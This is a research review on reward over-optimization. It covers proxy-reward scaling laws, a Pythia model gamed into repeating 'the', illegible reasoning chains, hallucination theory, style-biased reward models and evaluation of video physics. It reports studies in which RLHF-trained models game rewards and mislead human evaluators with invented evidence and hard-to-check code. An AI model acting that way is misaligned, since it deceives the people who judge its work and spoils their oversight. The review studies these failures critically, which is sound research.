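Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)]

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility, so utility grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall in utility mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy might keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that over-optimization comes from a dependence between error and utility, because the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed.

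One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the proxy on them. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add together, dividing the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but didn't test it.

### Later replications

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct alignment methods, which train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score, and the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality. It didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length is unlikely to be the whole problem.

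The newest and largest version of the experiment is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They wanted to know how much KL divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their mathematical model, responses have independent bell-curve utilities with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. After M comparisons and K nats of KL divergence, the gain in utility is at most

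σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

While K is the smaller of the two terms, the gain can grow with the square root of the KL divergence, as it does at the start of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves. Once K exceeds the other term, more optimization can't help, because the comparisons contain no further information about which responses are best.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this prediction about data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. Adding data therefore brings very small gains. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent.

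The experiment can't settle the exact form of the curve, because ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M) for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free comparisons, √(ln M) fit clearly better. The team got similar results when they approximated the KL-regularized optimum by reweighting the same responses. But they trained no policy, so the results cover only the range that a few thousand samples per prompt can reach, or about 8 nats.

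They also plotted the gold scores for four of the prompts. All four distributions had a slightly longer tail on the side of bad responses. This is some further evidence against heavy tails at the high end, although the plots show the gold scores and not the proxies' errors.

### Training without a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues used a KL penalty in only one set of their reinforcement learning experiments. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence from the base model, but at any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their training method, PPO, also discourages large changes from one update to the next, so it somewhat restrained the policy even without a KL penalty.

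Many developers have since dropped the penalty when training on problems with checkable answers. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that recommend this, including the one that introduced DAPO, on the grounds that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. A good argument for the change is that a reward model learns from responses close to the base model's and becomes less reliable further away, but a program that compares a final number with the known answer is equally accurate however strange the reasoning is.

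But such a program checks only the answer, so it can't serve the penalty's other purpose of preserving variety and readable language. Standard GRPO keeps the penalty, and Dymetman notes that DeepSeek used GRPO to train the reasoning model R1.

### What over-optimized text looks like

In early OpenAI work on summarization, heavily over-optimized summaries still mentioned the subject of the original post, but in ungrammatical strings of headline-style phrases with misspelled words. Gao and colleagues mention a milder fault from other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. According to earlier work cited in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), using a sentiment classifier as the reward can lead a model to repeat a single token.

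Kwa and colleagues produced such a failure deliberately. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a proxy reward that added a heavy-tailed error to a reward model's score, which they treated as the true utility. The error depended on how often the response contained "the". Their software adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote little besides "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this failure. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find the kind of policy the theorem describes, at least when the error is extreme and easy to exploit.

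Over-optimized images, by contrast, often stay attractive but become nearly identical. A language model can also fail this way, by giving every user the same polished answer.

### Whether reward training makes reasoning harder to read

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, it doesn't favour readable reasoning. A comment under the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The commenter doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats a word for no apparent reason, and suggests that o3's writing drifted because nothing constrained it.

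Jose examined 14 models for *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent answers. The reasoning usually began clearly and got worse as it went on. Claude models' reasoning was more readable. In a post about the work, Jose suggests that reward training is the likely cause, because DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never writes this way.

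It is unclear whether the strange passages help models answer correctly. When Jose gave models only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply, which suggests the rest was useful. But Jose also found that among many responses to the same question, the less readable ones were neither better nor worse. Harder questions led to less readable reasoning, so a simple comparison across questions could be misleading.

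The result for R1 has also been hard to reproduce. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher ran Jose's code on the same science questions, changing only the company that hosted the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30, compared with Jose's 4.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4 percent of Jose's had scored above 7. A commenter on the rerun also had trouble reproducing the R1 result. Much of the gibberish may therefore come from how a particular company ran the model and not from how the model was trained. Small numerical errors could plausibly cause this, since one odd token makes another more likely.

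Sullivan and Koller avoided this problem by training their own models. They trained each of three small base models on school mathematics problems in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by using DAPO to reward correct final answers. DAPO normally has no KL penalty. To measure readability, they cut off each chain of thought at various points and asked three other language models to guess the answer it was leading to, without showing them the question. In the table, a negative difference means these readers guessed less well from the reward-trained model's reasoning.

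| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After imitation | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences hardly changed when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. Copies of Llama and Gemma that started from different random seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reward training than after imitation, so each run seems to have drifted in a different direction. Sullivan and Koller think language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its first answer.

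This explanation is plausible, but three models and one set of problems can't establish it, because Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The measure also favors the imitation-trained models, which copied the style of carefully written solutions that lead steadily toward the answer. Reasoning in good English that reached its result only in the last line would score worse.

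Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that readable reasoning may be incompatible with the best performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem measures drift as the KL divergence from human writing to the model's writing, including the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question wrong 10 percent of the time, and a model that explains itself in perfect English answers it wrong with probability δ. The wrong answers alone contribute about 0.1 · ln(0.1/δ) to the drift, which grows without limit as δ approaches zero. By this measure, a perfectly clear model that never makes a mistake has drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers can account for all the drift in the theorem, but argue that this still counts as a change in language.

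DeepSeek provides better evidence for a trade-off. According to Sullivan and Koller, R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but the model less accurate.

If R1's odd passages do come from training, they show that keeping a KL penalty doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a policy always inserts 20 odd tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000 under the base model. They add 184 nats to the KL divergence, far more than the policies in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments reached, but with β at 0.001, the penalty is only 0.18 points. A reward of one point for each correct answer is then enough to keep the odd tokens if they raise the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, or if the training algorithm mistakenly credits them with doing so.

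## How text can be fluent and still wrong

### One word about a drug

A false statement in ordinary English is harder to notice than odd tokens in a chain of reasoning, and a policy can often produce the false statement with far less KL divergence.

Suppose someone asks whether a certain drug is safe with alcohol, and it isn't. "Taking this drug with alcohol is dangerous" and "Taking this drug with alcohol is safe" have the same grammar, length and tone, so a reader who knows nothing about the drug can't tell which is true. Suppose the base model gives "safe" a probability of 30 percent and "dangerous" 70 percent. If reward training raises "safe" to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is

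0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79 nats

Most answers are now false, but they all read as well as before. At β = 0.1, the KL-regularized optimum shifts this much if the reward model scores the false, reassuring answer just 0.3 points higher than the true one.

The change would require a larger KL divergence if the base model gave the fact a higher probability. The table shows the KL divergence when a policy writes the given word 90 percent of the time.

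| Word | Base model's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| "safe", when the base model is unsure | 30% | 0.79 nats |
| "safe", when it is fairly sure of the danger | 1% | 3.8 nats |
| "safe", when it is almost certain of the danger | 0.01% | 8.0 nats |
| "of", which makes the sentence ungrammatical | 0.0001% | 12.1 nats |

A prior learned from text therefore prevents most grammatical errors, because almost every sentence in the training data is grammatical. It prevents only some false statements. A base model gives the false answer a low probability if it was trained on many warnings about this drug, but a higher one if it was trained on few.

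The prior can also favor false statements, because it measures what people write. If a misconception is so common that the base model repeats it 90 percent of the time, a policy that gives the correct answer 90 percent of the time has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from the base model, and the penalty lowers its score for making the correction.

### Why base models get facts wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why a base model can write grammatical text and still get many facts wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

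The explanation compares writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from errors. Spelling errors are easy to spot because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's.

To connect the two tasks, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains no errors, and half are errors drawn at random. Then

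error rate ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes an error. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which here means the difference between how often high-probability statements appear in the model's output and in real text. Ordinary imitation training tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling those probabilities would reduce the loss.

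The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistakes. If the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of E. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model writes statements with such low probabilities about as often as they occur in real text. The valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of its output, so the rest must be errors.

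For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this leads to a simple estimate that the model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, the base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem gives a weaker bound for small collections. In this example, even for a perfectly calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of only about 8 percent with a million training examples and about 18 percent with 100 million.

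Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, related drugs often interact with alcohol in similar ways, so a model may infer the right answer about a drug that its training data rarely mention. Some errors aren't caused by missing facts. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, reliably counts one.

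Not every system has to hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. But it isn't a good model of language, and the theorem applies to models trained to match their data closely.

The theory also doesn't depend on what makes a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true.

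### Reward models that prefer style

Reward training could correct the base model's errors if the reward model gave lower scores to text containing them. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an error barely changes the score. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The explanation said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake received 4.66.

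At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.01 points multiplies the odds of the correct word by only 1.1, so at the optimum the base model still almost entirely determines whether the fact is correct. The longer false answer's 0.18-point advantage multiplies its odds against the correct answer by about 6.

The full benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. For most of them, the language model GPT-4o wrote both a good and a bad response. In mathematics and programming, each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem. For general knowledge, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into a correct answer, and people checked the results.

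Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Comparing every good version with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three of these, the bad response has the more elaborate style.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. In the comparisons where style favoured the bad response, Skywork-Reward, one of the best, chose correctly only 46.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Over all nine comparisons, Skywork-Reward, which has 8 billion parameters, was 70.1 percent accurate. A reward model with 340 billion parameters did no better, at 69.5 percent.

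A detailed correct answer is often more useful than a short one, so preferring detail isn't always a mistake. But style affected these reward models' scores so much that it could outweigh an error. The models date from 2024, so the percentages may not describe current reward models. The inserted errors may also be easier or harder to detect than those a language model makes on its own.

### Human approval and correctness

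*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward training makes answers more correct or only more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is reward training with a score based on people's judgements.

In one task, a version of Llama-2-7B had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The team trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models.

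The other task was programming. The team rewarded a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem, out of an average of 34. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and the students could write tests and run the code. They judged responses to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether a response came from before or after reward training.

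| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

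Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. In one, it defended the first answer and then switched to the second. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented evidence, such as statistics, was more convincing. The model's programs also became harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the first test a student tried.

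The paper's time limit and error rate suggest that the question task was too hard for its evaluators. They had three minutes, but a typical adult needs about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. Even before reward training, they were wrong more than 40 percent of the time when choosing between two answers. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection. They examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which they argue made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

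The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary reward training teaches models to mislead people. It better supports the claim that people in a hurry accept fluent wrong answers, since the participants accepted between 30 and 47 percent of them before the disputed training began.

### Rewards that a program can check

One reply is that developers should reward only what a program can verify. A confident tone doesn't affect the result of a proof checker or a unit test, for example. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones.

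Wen and colleagues tried this by rewarding the same models for real correctness. A model earned a reward only if it chose the right answer to a question or wrote a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong responses that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the original rewards. Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the training code also applies to this comparison, but we would expect this result if the imperfect rewards had caused the problem.

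A check can still miss errors in whatever it doesn't cover. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the choice between two answers, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often couldn't decide whether the model was right. Unit tests can miss errors on any input they don't include, and rewarding programs for passing only the two easiest tests is an extreme case. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they wanted to prove.

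Checkable rewards can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" can never score higher than a guess. In the drug example, a model that is 70 percent sure should always write "dangerous" to maximize its score. If its confidence is accurate, it will be wrong in 30 percent of such cases. Nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty, including SWE-bench, which uses unit tests to check a model's repairs to software.

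Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability c, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50 percent means a penalty of 1 point, and 90 percent means 9 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) With a threshold of 75 percent, a model that is 70 percent sure about the drug should say it doesn't know.

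For many questions, no program can work out the answer, so someone has to establish it before a program can check text against it. A developer could check statements about drugs against a database of known interactions, for example, but the reward would then be only as accurate and complete as the database.

### Faces, apples and shadows

Image generators may seem to avoid this problem. A generated portrait of no particular person contains no claims, so it mostly needs to look like a face. This is partly why faces are a favourable example in the dispute over image generators and human values.

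But a picture can also look natural and still be wrong, as when someone asks for three red apples on a blue plate and gets four. Suppose a generator draws four apples 30 percent of the time and three otherwise. If fine-tuning raises the share with four to 90 percent without otherwise changing either kind of picture, the KL divergence is 0.79 nats. This is the same as in the drug example, even though an extra apple changes thousands of pixels and the false answer changes only one word.

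Rewards for images can also ignore such errors. For example, an attractive picture of four apples can do as well as one of three on the aesthetic score used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion.

An image can have the wrong shadows or perspective even when nobody asked for anything specific. On flat ground in sunlight, the shadows of upright posts are parallel. A picture in which they run in unrelated directions shows an impossible scene, although each post and each shadow may look natural on its own. The same is true of a picture of a building whose parallel edges recede toward different vanishing points.

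These errors differ in what a person needs to detect them. They can check the number of apples with only the picture and the request, and the shadows with only the picture and some geometry. Checking the sentence about the drug takes outside knowledge, because the sentence itself doesn't show whether it is true. Some images also take outside knowledge to check, such as a portrait of a particular person or a diagram of a particular machine.

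### Realism and physics in video

Video offers a more direct test, because researchers can film what really happens next. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Physics-IQ by filming 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. They filmed each experiment twice with three cameras, which gave 396 videos of 8 seconds each.

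A video model receives the first 3 seconds, or just their last frame, and usually a description of the scene. It then generates the next 5 seconds. Three measures compare where, when and how much movement occurs in the generated and real videos, and a fourth compares their pixels. The combined score is scaled so that a second real take of the same experiment would score 100 against the first.

To measure realism, the team showed a real and a generated video of the same experiment to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can interpret video, and asked it which was generated. If it can't tell them apart, it should be right about half the time. The table shows the results for four of the eight systems.

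| Video model | How often Gemini identified the generated video | Physics-IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 55.6% | 10.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | 74.8% | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet, several input frames | 77.3% | 29.5 |
| Lumiere, several input frames | 86.9% | 23.0 |

Sora made the most realistic videos of the eight systems but had the lowest physics score. VideoPoet scored highest, but still got less than a third of what a second real recording of the same scene would get. In one experiment, a burning match was lowered into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway's continuation looked realistic, but a candle appeared from nowhere and the match lit it.

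Across the eight systems, Motamed and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy. This doesn't show that the two are unrelated, because with only eight systems a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Sora also tended to cut to a different shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which lowers its score even if the physics is right.

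In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark, with two of its original researchers as advisers. They found that about a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong. One left out the speed of a rolling ball, so even a person couldn't have predicted what would happen. Many of the real videos also contained movement unrelated to the experiment, which counted toward the score. The team rewrote prompts, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. They then tested six newer models.

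| Video model | Original evaluation | Verified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-N | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

The corrections changed the ranking, but every model still scored far below 100. Better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's score under the original method, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. So part of what looked like poor physics was poor camera control. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, but only 12.7 when the team tested it in April 2026.

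Even the corrected benchmark compares each generated video with only one real outcome, so it can penalize a different outcome that is also physically possible. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of the physics is wrong. The newer scores also measure only physics, so we can't use them to tell whether the gap between realism and accuracy has narrowed. But the match and the candle are enough to show that images do have a counterpart to fluent falsehoods.

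### Medium or task

The difference between text and images here comes mainly from the task. An output can be natural and still wrong whenever it has to match something outside itself, such as a request, a law of physics or a fact. An answer about a drug and a forecast of where a ball will roll both have to match the world. A portrait of an imaginary person and a poem have little to match, so naturalness is a large part of their quality.

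Kalai and colleagues' theorem supports this view because it applies to any model trained to match a distribution, not only to those that write one word at a time. Suppose someone asks an image generator for the front door of a particular house that appears in only one training photograph. The door's colour is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, so the generator may well draw a convincing door in the wrong colour.

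The difference between text and pictures still matters somewhat. People mostly use text to make claims, and a single word can reverse a claim. They can check many pictures at a glance, but checking a sentence often means looking something up. Pictures that carry technical information can't be checked at a glance either. In a generated chart of drug doses, one bar of the wrong height could be as dangerous as the word "safe" used wrongly, and the chart would look as professional as a correct one.
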